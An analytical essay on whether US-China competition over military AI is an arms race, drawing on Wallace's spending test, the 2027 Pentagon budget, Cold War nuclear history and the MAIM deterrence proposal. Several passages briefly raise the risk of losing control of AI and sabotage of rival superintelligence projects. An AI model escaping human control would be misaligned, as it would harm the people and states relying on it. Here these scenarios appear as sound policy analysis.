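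In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, responded to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He said China opposes using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance", as quoted by TRT World (2026). Hegseth had promised "Military AI Dominance" two months earlier. Jiang also warned that the world of *The Terminator* could come true, according to Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. Robert Work had used the same film in 2016 to describe what America's competitors might do.

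The PLA is watching what the United States does as well as what it says. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) note in *PLA Watch #18* that PLA commentary on how the United States uses AI in war has increased.

The bluntest Chinese version of this view comes from Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, who is not an official. He said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and would keep strengthening its own position, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Denying others dominance is a different goal from seeking it, but both require much the same chips, models and drones, so an American planner who sees only the purchases cannot tell which goal China is pursuing.

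Much less is known about what China has fielded. At an exercise in 2025 it showed four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons. At a parade that September it displayed an anti-drone microwave weapon, for which the manufacturer claims a range of 3 km, as Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) reports. Neither display shows how many such systems the PLA has or how well they would work in battle. There is some evidence of use in military healthcare, where an analysis cited by The Cipher Brief found the PLA using DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight* reports that it is otherwise unclear which AI models the PLA uses, and that at least seven university laboratories supporting the armed forces have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips. China's doctrine of intelligentised warfare is therefore much better documented than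 its fielded capability. Hegseth's strategy is also a plan, and its deadlines are not evidence that anyone met them.

### Objections and replies

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and firms linked to the United States created almost all of the narrative of a Chinese drive for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the government about the state of AI and gain from policies that help them compete. In past arms build-ups, groups in that position exaggerated foreign threats.

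Supporters of racing have two good answers to Rendall and colleagues' evidence about superintelligence. A secret programme would not look like a race from outside, so the absence of public signs is only modest evidence against one. And China could ignore superintelligence while putting ordinary AI into drones, targeting and cyber operations as fast as it can. The evidence has little bearing on that contest, which Hegseth's projects mostly address.

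Their other objection is that a race could be disastrous even for a country that correctly distrusts its rival. In the stag-hunt example, the threshold for restraint depends on how much worse lone restraint is than a race by both sides. Suppose that mutual racing is worth only −1 instead of 2, because it could end in war or in an AI that nobody controls. With lone restraint still at −2, the threshold drops from 80% to 50%, and the government that was 75% sure now holds back. A value that low is much easier to defend for a race to superintelligence than for one in logistics software or drone guidance, where few people would accept it.

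Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could make AI safer. In his view, a country with a healthy lead can use part of it for safety work, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan depends on China neither attacking first nor refusing the terms, and on Washington using its lead for safety. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, leaders were fully safe only when far ahead, but current estimates put the American lead at months.

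Critics also dispute that winning the contest over ordinary military AI would bring safety. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame, argues that a winner-takes-all approach will cost enormous sums and could make future conflicts or accidents more likely. He doubts AI will give sound advice in a crisis and thinks relying on it more heavily could weaken human control. He proposes voluntary steps that states could take alone or in pairs, such as tightening information security and keeping advanced AI away from rogue actors.

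Supporters reply that armed forces need AI to detect threats and make decisions at the speed of modern war, and that voluntary promises are worth little when nobody can check them. The objection to promises is stronger against a promise not to build a useful weapon than against Quaranto's examples, because a state that secures its models against theft or keeps people in charge of nuclear weapons benefits even if its rival does nothing. Quaranto himself accepts that AI might help deter a war between great powers.

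### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Glaser's point about motives rules out much of the evidence that both camps use, because a frightened China and a greedy one might both officially promise peace, set the 2030 target and buy AI. Either might also start a secret crash programme to build superintelligence, so finding one would show that China is racing, but not why. Such a programme might at least be hard to hide, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips and China is several years behind in making the most advanced ones.

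Taiwan is ambiguous too. Most Americans would say that seeking control of it goes beyond seeking safety, but the U.S. Intelligence Community reports that Beijing also sees the island as a tool Washington uses against China's rise. China could be both greedy about Taiwan and frightened of the United States. Forces suited only to a landing there would be weak evidence about China's ambitions elsewhere, but AI-enabled forces built to seize territory it has never claimed would be strong evidence for the deterrence model.

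China's behaviour when American pressure eases should be more informative. If the PLA slowed a programme after the United States delayed its own, fear would be the likelier motive, whereas speeding up to exploit the delay would strengthen the case for racing. Friendlier talk would not settle the question, because the agencies think Chinese leaders sometimes reduce tension partly to gain time.

The same goes for calls for oversight. The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 Dong Jun, China's defence minister, urged countries to share experience and set rules for AI. An aggressive government could make that speech without giving anything up. It would be much more reluctant to let inspectors see a programme in which it was ahead, or to accept a limit that made attacking Taiwan harder. A refusal would be harder to interpret than an acceptance, because a weaker state that feared attack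 would also want to hide its vulnerabilities.

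## The view that this is competition but not an arms race

Some analysts accept that the great powers are in a dangerous competition over military AI but think "arms race" is the wrong name for it. The name was in use by 2015, when a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Michael Griffin, then a US under secretary of defense, said in 2018 that there might be such a race but that the United States was not yet in it. By 2020 Will Roper, who ran the Air Force's purchasing, was warning about a "digital arms race with China".

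In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that AI is not a weapon and that armed forces were spending far too little on it to be racing. He still saw a security dilemma, which brings risks from speed and poor testing. He advised governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" because such claims may encourage rivals to take shortcuts. His argument about spending was strong in 2021. It looks much weaker against the Pentagon's latest budget request, but Congress has not approved most of that money.

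### A technology like electricity

Scharre builds on the work of Heather Roff and Michael Horowitz. Roff wrote in 2019 that the arms-race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile or a tank.

Countries may well be racing to adopt such a technology across their whole economies, and the winners could gain a lot of military power. Britain and Germany industrialised early and more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by only 7%. Europe's share of the world's manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62% in 1900, while China's fell from about a third to 6%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. Scharre therefore expects the larger long-term advantages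 of AI to come from civilian uses that raise productivity. More recently he has described the military side as an "adoption competition", emphasising how quickly armed forces can use a technology that is already widely available.

This argument counts against a race in AI itself, but it doesn't rule out a race in weapons that depend on AI. Steel and steam turbines were also general-purpose technologies, and Britain and Germany still raced to build battleships that used them. Whether states are now doing something similar with drones can be judged mostly from their budgets.

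### Wallace's test

Scharre takes his definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, whose 1979 article *Arms Races and Escalation* defined an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth must come from the competition itself, not from domestic causes. The countries' foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities must be roughly comparable. A state that merely modernises its forces is not in an arms race, even if it has a particular rival in mind.

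According to Wallace, military spending normally grew by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20% to 25%. A budget doubles in almost 16 years at 4.5% annual growth, about seven at 10%, and about three at 25%. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most also look for unusually rapid growth in spending or forces.

Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions for an arms race about interdependence and comparable strength, but did not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal 2020, roughly 0.7% of a total above $700 billion. Scharre called such estimates crude. Adding private investment would make the figure much larger, but most of that money does not go into weapons.

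Even a doubling of AI spending could not have produced an arms race by Wallace's measure, which is based on the budget's growth rate. Raising the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5% to 10% takes an extra $35 billion in a year, seven times the total Bloomberg Government had found for AI research.

Scharre accepts one looser use of the term. Biologists speak of an arms race when predators and prey keep adapting to each other, and he thinks armed forces could enter a similar "arms race in speed" without abnormal growth in their budgets.

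### The 2027 budget request

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, 42% more than the year before. Inflation accounts for only a little of that, so the requested increase is far above Wallace's threshold.

One of the steepest increases is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). It took over Replicator, a Biden administration programme to acquire thousands of drones cheap enough to lose, particularly for use in the Pacific. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon now wants $54.6 billion for it, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. That is about 3.6% of the request, five times the share Scharre cited for all AI research. The group's extra money alone would raise the military budget by about 5% from the previous year's total of about $1.06 trillion, which is about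 as much as Wallace says a whole military budget normally grows in a year.

These figures are not like for like with the 0.7%, though. Most of the group's money would not pay for AI, and the request puts a lot of AI spending elsewhere. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks down $53.6 billion of the drone money and lists three separate AI items:

| Item | Billion dollars | What it would pay for |
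|---|---|---|
| Drone purchases | 16.9 | Uncrewed systems for air, land, sea and underwater |
| Counter-drone defences | 14.4 | Protection for more than 250 sites, including interceptors |
| Contested logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites, containers and transport to keep drones supplied under attack |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software and controls that let uncrewed systems work together |
| Force generation | 4.3 | Staff, training and exercises |
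| AI infrastructure | 46.0 | Government-owned computing and regional computing centres |
| AI-enabled deterrence | 2.4 | Classified |
| Pace-setting AI projects | 0.5 | The projects in Hegseth's January strategy |

A narrow count of AI spending would include only the autonomy software, the classified programme and Hegseth's projects, which total $7.4 billion. That is about 0.5% of the request, a smaller share than in 2020. Adding the computing centres brings the total to $53.4 billion and the share back to 3.6%. Neither count includes AI in the armed services' regular budgets. The label "research and development" doesn't help to separate software from hardware either. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the request, told reporters that the Pentagon can buy equipment with research money, though it doesn't usually buy large quantities of one item.

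The drones and logistics make the comparison with Scharre's figure worse, but they also weaken his argument that AI is not a weapon. A one-way attack drone is a weapon, and a state that buys thousands of them is arming in the ordinary sense. For the question of whether there is an arms race in AI-enabled weapons, the $16.9 billion for purchases is more relevant than the $46 billion for computing.

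The jump from $225.9 million also exaggerates the growth, because other offices were already buying drones. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone defences in fiscal 2026. Its 2027 request for drones and counter-drone weapons is more than $70 billion. If the categories are reasonably comparable, spending would roughly quadruple, rather than grow more than 200-fold as it does in the DAWG's own figures.

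It might not do even that in a single year, because the Department of War calls the $53.6 billion a multi-year investment. Spread evenly over four years, for instance, it would come to $13.4 billion a year, or a little over 1% of the fiscal 2026 total.

### What Congress had enacted by December 2026

Congress had enacted none of the 2027 request by early December 2026. The regular budget contained $1 billion of the money requested for the DAWG. The other $53.6 billion depended on a separate $350 billion bill that the administration wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some budget measures by simple majority. Republicans had used reconciliation in the previous budget cycle to provide about $150 billion for defence.

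That second bill, for $350 billion, was in serious trouble. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reported in October that the House had passed a budget resolution with room for only $60 billion of defence money, mostly for munitions and the cost of current conflicts, and that the Senate had stalled. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that by the end of November, Republican lawmakers did not expect the bill to pass before Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

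The regular budget was also late. None of the twelve annual spending bills had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, largely at fiscal 2026 levels, so for now $225.9 million is probably a better guide to what the DAWG can spend than $54.6 billion. The White House had also asked for exceptions in case another stopgap ran until the end of March. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), by the law firm Akin, lists exceptions that include $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and more than $20 billion for submarines, but nothing for the DAWG.

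*Defense, 2027*, a draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans, is the best indication of what Congress might accept. It would provide $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the DAWG. If the draft also keeps the $1 billion in the regular request, the group would get about $4 billion, which is almost 18 times its 2026 budget but less than 0.4% of a bill worth nearly $1.1 trillion.

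The appropriators object mostly to the method of funding, not to drones. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that one-time money gives manufacturers no reason to expand. It adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. Even if the new bill passed, actual spending would probably rise more slowly than the headline figure suggests.

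A one-year surge would also look different from a race. If Congress approved the full $1.5 trillion for 2027, and the regular budget of $1.15 trillion grew by 5% in 2028 with no second special bill, the total would jump by 42% and then fall to about $1.21 trillion. Growth over the two years would average about 7% a year, below Wallace's threshold.

The Pentagon wants to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, with its own powers to buy and deploy uncrewed systems, and it published milestones for the plan on 3 December. Support in Congress looked tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Jay Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, had acknowledged that some priorities might have to wait until fiscal 2028 if the reconciliation money did not arrive.

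### China's budget

An arms race needs at least two participants. In recent years Beijing has announced defence budget increases of about 7% a year, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for a race.

In its 2024 report to Congress on China's armed forces, the Pentagon estimated that real spending was 40% to 90% higher than the announced budget. The hidden spending makes China's military larger than it appears, but it doesn't show that spending is growing faster than announced. If the hidden part is always half as large as the announced part, total spending also grows by 7%, like the announced budget. But if the hidden part rose in one year from 40% of the announced budget to 44%, total spending would grow by about 10%. The Pentagon's range is too wide to reveal a change that small, so outside estimates cannot show whether China passes the test.

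Figures for AI alone are older and scarcer. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy used purchasing records from 2020 to estimate that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The US figure for the same period, $5 billion, covers research and development rather than purchases, so the two figures don't show which country was spending more. They do suggest that neither was spending enough on AI to change how fast its total military budget grew. China publishes no figure for military AI spending that would show what has happened since.

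### The parade and the Fury

High spending on both sides would still not make this an arms race, because Wallace's definition requires the rivalry to cause the spending. One recent episode looks like a direct reaction to a rival. China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in September 2025, and US officials concluded that their own programme was lagging. Anduril, an American weapons company, then began production earlier than planned on its Fury, a jet-powered drone designed to fly alongside crewed fighters.

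This is more useful evidence than a speech about winning a race, because it connects a Chinese display with a judgement in Washington and a change in an American production schedule. But the US Air Force chose Anduril to develop the aircraft in April 2024, well over a year before the parade, so the parade may have sped up the programme but did not start it. Anduril also had commercial reasons to begin early, with a new factory and the prospect of a large order.

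The episode also shows only one side reacting. An arms race would require China to respond in turn, for example by buying more uncrewed aircraft after the Fury entered production. PLA commentary on American uses of AI has grown, but that is much weaker evidence of a response than an order for aircraft would be.

Replicator is a similar but broader case. When Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it in 2023, she presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers, which is strong evidence of motive. Its successor has a less specific purpose, and officials presenting the 2027 budget request talked a good deal about a war other than a possible one with China.

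### Learning from Ukraine

Armed forces might buy the same drones without reacting to each other, if they were all learning from the war in Ukraine. Whitney gave this reason when he told DefenseScoop that the United States had to learn to use Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones, cheaply and in large numbers, to protect its own forces. He also said that drones and the defences against them now change within weeks, while defence production typically takes years. The Department of War likewise attributes its mass purchase of small drones to "lessons learned from recent conflicts".

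If Washington and Beijing are raising their drone budgets mainly in response to the war in Ukraine rather than to each other, Wallace's condition is not met. Spending could be just as high as in an arms race, but restraint by one side would do little to slow the other, which could still learn from the war.

The kinds of equipment help somewhat to separate the two causes. Small attack drones are the obvious lesson of Ukraine, whereas the Fury, a large jet that accompanies fighters, is better evidence of rivalry with China. The counter-drone defences, which account for $14.4 billion of the $53.6 billion, or more than a quarter, would be useful against almost any enemy. They should also alarm China less than the attack drones do, because interceptors around a base are hard to use for an invasion. The logistics money may have more to do with the distances of the Pacific, although the Department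 of War does not name a region.

Both explanations can be true. The Pentagon may have learned from the war in Ukraine what to buy, while the prospect of a war over Taiwan explains why it wants so much. The Senate Appropriations Committee gives both reasons. It names China first among the adversaries its bill is meant to deter, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea, and it criticises the armed forces for their "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields".

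Comparing drone budgets across countries would help show whether the war in Ukraine or rivalry caused the increases. If states that have no quarrel with China increased their drone budgets at the same time and by similar proportions, the war would be the more likely cause. A much sharper rise in the United States, China and Taiwan than elsewhere would suggest rivalry.

Much of the rest of the 42% increase has little to do with either. The $350 billion includes $113.1 billion for the defence industry, which the Department of War links to President Trump's revival of American manufacturing, and $36 billion mostly for barracks, family housing and other facilities. Part of the $47 billion for munitions would replace interceptors US forces have already fired. AI and autonomous systems account for $102.5 billion, at most about a quarter of the increase. Even if Congress had approved everything,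 the result would have been a general military build-up with a large AI component.

### Which conditions are met

| Wallace's condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Abnormal growth in US spending | Requested, but not enacted |
| Abnormal growth in Chinese spending at the same time | Not met on announced figures; uncertain on outside estimates |
| Rivalry causes the growth | Partly supported, mainly by Replicator and the Fury |
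| Closely connected defence policies | Arguably met |
| Roughly comparable capabilities | Arguably met |

Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds under Wallace's definition, but by a smaller margin than in 2021, when AI spending was well below the level the definition requires. The United States now has a plan that would meet the spending condition on its own side, though Congress is the main obstacle to carrying it out.

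The first figure to watch is actual US spending. Ignoring inflation, growth above 10% a year from about $1.06 trillion in fiscal 2026 would mean more than $1.16 trillion in 2027 and $1.28 trillion in 2028. The second year would distinguish sustained growth from a one-time surge. For China, the useful figure would be an outside estimate of total spending that uses the same method every year, so that changes in the estimate reflect changes in spending rather than in the method.

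Those totals could still show an arms race in missiles and ships. To call it an AI arms race, an analyst would also need a consistent count of what both countries spend on AI and autonomous weapons, and evidence that each country's spending rises after the other's. No such public figures exist for China, and the American ones depend heavily on whether the count includes data centres or shipping containers full of drones.

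## How far the comparison with nuclear arms racing holds

People who call military AI an arms race often have the Cold War in mind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the scholars it covers, like Scharre, do not call the whole competition over AI an arms race, but accept that it could include a race in military uses. The Cold War record is disputed, so the comparison depends on which version of that history people remember.

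### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. Over the next few weeks the Soviet Union launched the world's first two artificial satellites. According to a CIA (1975) history, American intelligence analysts quickly wrote a special estimate judging that the Soviet missile programme might be on a "crash" basis.

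Their forecasts of the Soviet force then fell sharply:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time |

These figures come from an internal review in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), which adds that even the last estimate was somewhat high. The forecast of February 1960 was therefore at least five times too high, and perhaps 20 times or more.

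The analysts could not see missile factories or most of the places where the Soviet Union might have put launchers, so they did not treat the lack of evidence for missiles as proof that there were none. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but American defence planners needed some. They also assumed that Soviet leaders would want a large force quickly, while American bomber bases were still vulnerable. But Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimate by exaggerating his country's strength.

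Satellites eventually corrected the estimates of Soviet missile strength. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the first successful Corona spy satellite mission narrowed the uncertainty in August 1960, and another mission provided definitive proof in late 1961. Some officials still resisted. In the September 1961 estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the head of Air Force intelligence insisted that the Soviets had about 50 launchers, arguing in part that their aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial force.

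Meanwhile the United States built up its forces in response to the forecasts. By September 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, according to *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech by Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967). McNamara also argued that better information about Soviet plans would have made so large a force unnecessary. But misperception cannot explain the whole buildup, because the agencies had corrected their estimate a year before the first Minuteman entered service, and the United States kept adding missiles for years.

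### Missile defence and multiple warheads

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected that it would have 16 to 32 launchers in 1967 or 1968. It also described a system near Leningrad that might have been meant for use against either missiles or aircraft, and that turned out to be for use against aircraft.

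Missile defence can alarm a rival because it might stop the few missiles the rival has left after a surprise attack. The United States responded by putting several warheads on each missile and aiming them at different targets, a design known as a MIRV. Suppose a defender has 32 interceptors and each always destroys one warhead. An attacker who fires 40 missiles gets eight warheads through if each missile carries one, and 368 if each carries ten.

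The Pentagon sped up work on Poseidon, a submarine missile that would carry multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), partly as a hedge against a larger Soviet missile defence and Soviet MIRVs. McNamara had seen no evidence of a Soviet MIRV programme, but he prepared for weapons the Soviets might build because waiting for proof could have left him too little time to respond.

There was also pressure to build an American missile defence. McNamara told Johnson in another draft memorandum that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a system called Nike-X to protect 25 cities, and Congress provided money to prepare for production. In September 1967 McNamara warned of a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" in which the Soviets would respond to a heavy American defence by enlarging their offensive forces to cancel it out (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).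 In the same speech he endorsed a smaller system, officially to defend against China.

The 1972 ABM Treaty limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty largely stopped the contest in defences, but not the growth in warheads. An accompanying agreement limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun deploying MIRVs in 1970, partly in response to the threat of Soviet missile defences, and kept them after the treaty limited those defences. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s.

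Better satellites ended fears of a missile gap, but they would have helped less here. Photographs could show a launcher near Leningrad, but not what its missiles were for or what Moscow would build in five years.

### Did each side really react to the other?

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought McNamara's account was mostly wrong. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared 51 forecasts that American defense secretaries had made from 1962 onwards with what the Soviets deployed. The middle of the forecast range was too high in only two cases, and even the top of the range was too high in only nine. For ICBMs, the middle forecast averaged 67% of the actual number.

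This is strong evidence against the claim that American officials always overestimated Soviet forces. The missile gap was still a real error, as Wohlstetter accepted, but it ended before his sample began. He thought embarrassment over it had encouraged officials to underestimate Soviet forces afterward. He also pointed out that they had underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe by roughly as much as they had overestimated ICBMs in their forecast for 1963.

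Wohlstetter also doubted that overestimating a rival must lead to a build-up, since a threat can look so large that answering it seems futile. A 1958 study imagined the Soviets building 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West then building half a million. Wohlstetter noted that half a million missiles would have cost more than America's national product, so Washington would have stopped long before then. American spending on strategic forces had fallen since 1961. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* recounts his conclusion that there could be no race "between parties moving in quite different directions". Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) describes how Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, defended the action-reaction idea against him.

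Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure an arms race by spending or by how many targets each side can threaten. With MIRVs, the United States could threaten more targets while spending less. The history supports a weaker version of McNamara's claim. Each superpower did respond to the other, but often late, and it also acted for domestic reasons. Wohlstetter quotes a description of these interactions as "muffled, lagged and very complex". If military AI works the same way, an American purchase may affect Chinese plans without leading to a matching Chinese purchase a year later.

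### Nuclear weapons and AI, point by point

| | Nuclear weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Countability** | Satellites could eventually count silos, submarines and bombers | Software is hard to see and easy to copy |
| **Scarce materials** | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, mainly for training large models |
| **Ownership** | Governments controlled the technology from the start | Private companies develop much of it |
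| **Clarity of effects** | Obvious after Hiroshima | Disputed, and dependent on how forces use it |
| **Length of a lead** | Four years for the first American monopoly | Months between leading models, but years for armed forces to absorb them |
| **A cap on the contest** | A secure second strike | None of its own |

The most important difference may be that missiles are easier to count than military AI systems. Satellites dispelled the imagined missile gap in about four years because ICBMs needed launch sites that were visible from above. Analysts can also use satellite images to count data centres, and perhaps to estimate how many chips they hold, but this mostly sets an upper limit on what a country could be doing, and doesn't show whether the chips are training a targeting system or a shopping assistant. An imagined "AI gap" could therefore last longer than the missile gap did.

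Chips are the best candidate for a modern equivalent of uranium. Hatz describes several proposals that rely on controlling them, because they are physical objects and only a few firms can make the most advanced ones. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Theft is also a bigger problem. A spy who stole a bomb design in 1945 still needed uranium or plutonium to build the bomb, but a stolen copy of an AI model is already trained and needs far fewer chips to run than it took to train.

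Private ownership makes AI more visible in some ways, since companies advertise their models, but it also spreads the technology and shortens any lead. Even strict secrecy might do little to preserve a lead. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project as evidence that rival AI teams would also stay close behind a secret programme.

The bombing of Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do to a city, but rival states may not learn what military AI can do until it is used in a war.

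Nuclear rivals could eventually stop building because extra warheads added little once enough would survive an attack to retaliate (last row of the table). In 1967 the United States had more than 2,200 weapons on alert, and McNamara calculated that 400 would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. There is no obvious point at which a country has enough military AI, because a drone that beats today's defences may fail against next year's. Still, the main AI rivals already have nuclear weapons. If those weapons remain secure, they limit what the winner of an AI race could do with its lead.

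### Could AI find the submarines?

A secure second strike depends largely on keeping nuclear weapons hidden. Submarines hide in the ocean, and mobile launchers move between forests, tunnels and roads. AI could in principle track them by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and radio intercepts. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts fear this, while others fear an AI-designed missile defence good enough to stop every warhead.

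James Fearon answers these fears in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a rehearsal. If the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 targets, there would be an 87% chance that at least one survived. At 99.9% per target, that chance would still be 18%.

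The defender can also build decoys, choose routes at random and disconnect its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could put its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could use Lake Baikal. A cyberattack on command systems might disable the defender's weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy them or overthrow the government.

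Fearon thinks perfect missile defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably or travel with decoys, and a state that doubts its missiles will get through can use torpedoes or smuggle bombs into enemy cities. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences and the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which fits the action-reaction pattern with a lag of many years.

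Fearon's argument works best for large arsenals. With only 20 targets and the same 99% chance of destroying each, the attacker destroys them all 82% of the time, so a country with a few poorly hidden weapons is much more vulnerable. The arithmetic also assumes that weapons fail independently, but many could fail together if a single flaw let an attacker disable the whole command system. Countermeasures take time, so a sudden advance in AI could expose a force before its owner had adapted. Fearon's conclusion applies to states that arrange their forces well, which includes reacting fast enough.

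The remedies create new dangers. A missile that needs no contact after launch is harder to hack, but its owner may be unable to recall it.

### Why fear could matter even if it is wrong

Leaders act on what they believe about a rival's forces, and for four years American leaders believed in Soviet missiles that did not exist. A similar mistake about a rival's military AI would be most dangerous in a crisis.

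Suppose that a government expects to lose nothing if neither side attacks, 100 if its rival strikes first and 90 if it strikes first itself. Striking first reduces its loss only slightly because enough of the rival's weapons would survive to retaliate. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the probability of a rival attack, so striking first looks better only if it is more than 90% sure that an attack is coming. If it wrongly believes that AI can find most of the rival's weapons, its expected loss from striking first falls to 40, and it needs to be only more than 40% sure. The rival may believe the same about its own AI. Each side would then know that the other has more reason to strike first, and would think an attack even more likely.

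Fearon thinks a planned nuclear attack out of the blue would remain unlikely, because few prizes would be worth the risk. He is more concerned about this kind of mutual fear in a crisis or at the start of a war. Rendall and colleagues share this concern, and note that the Soviet Union built a partly automated retaliation system, known as the "dead hand", which a weaker state might be tempted to copy.

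Experts agree less about how to reduce the fear. In her chapter of the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be especially dangerous, and that faster, more open development could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself leads competitors to neglect safety and security. Kreps's case depends on openness, which would be hard to maintain if governments thought a lead was worth hiding.

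### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different source of stability in 2025. During the Cold War, mutual assured destruction meant that neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a state does not try to dominate the world with superintelligence because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centres. The three think it is easy enough that the great powers are already in roughly this position. Hatz notes that their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors and making the United States more competitive.

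An important difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is timing. A nuclear power can wait until after an attack to retaliate, but under MAIM a rival has to act before the project succeeds, when it is least sure what the project is.

One objection is that such a project may be hard to detect. Supporters can reply that spies could look for the many chips and staff it needs. But spies also make mistakes. Suppose that 5 out of 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that an intelligence agency detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. On average, it will flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 harmless projects. About two thirds of the sabotage would then hit harmless projects.

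Red lines are also harder to draw for AI. A missile launch is a clear event, but AI improves in many small steps, and a company that automates some of its own research may be seeking only market share. Supporters of MAIM can point out that nuclear deterrence worked without perfectly clear lines, for example over Berlin. Brundage thinks tying threats to agreed safety standards would help, because states would know in advance what would bring a response. That would make MAIM less arbitrary, but rivals would first have to agree on the standards and on how to check compliance.

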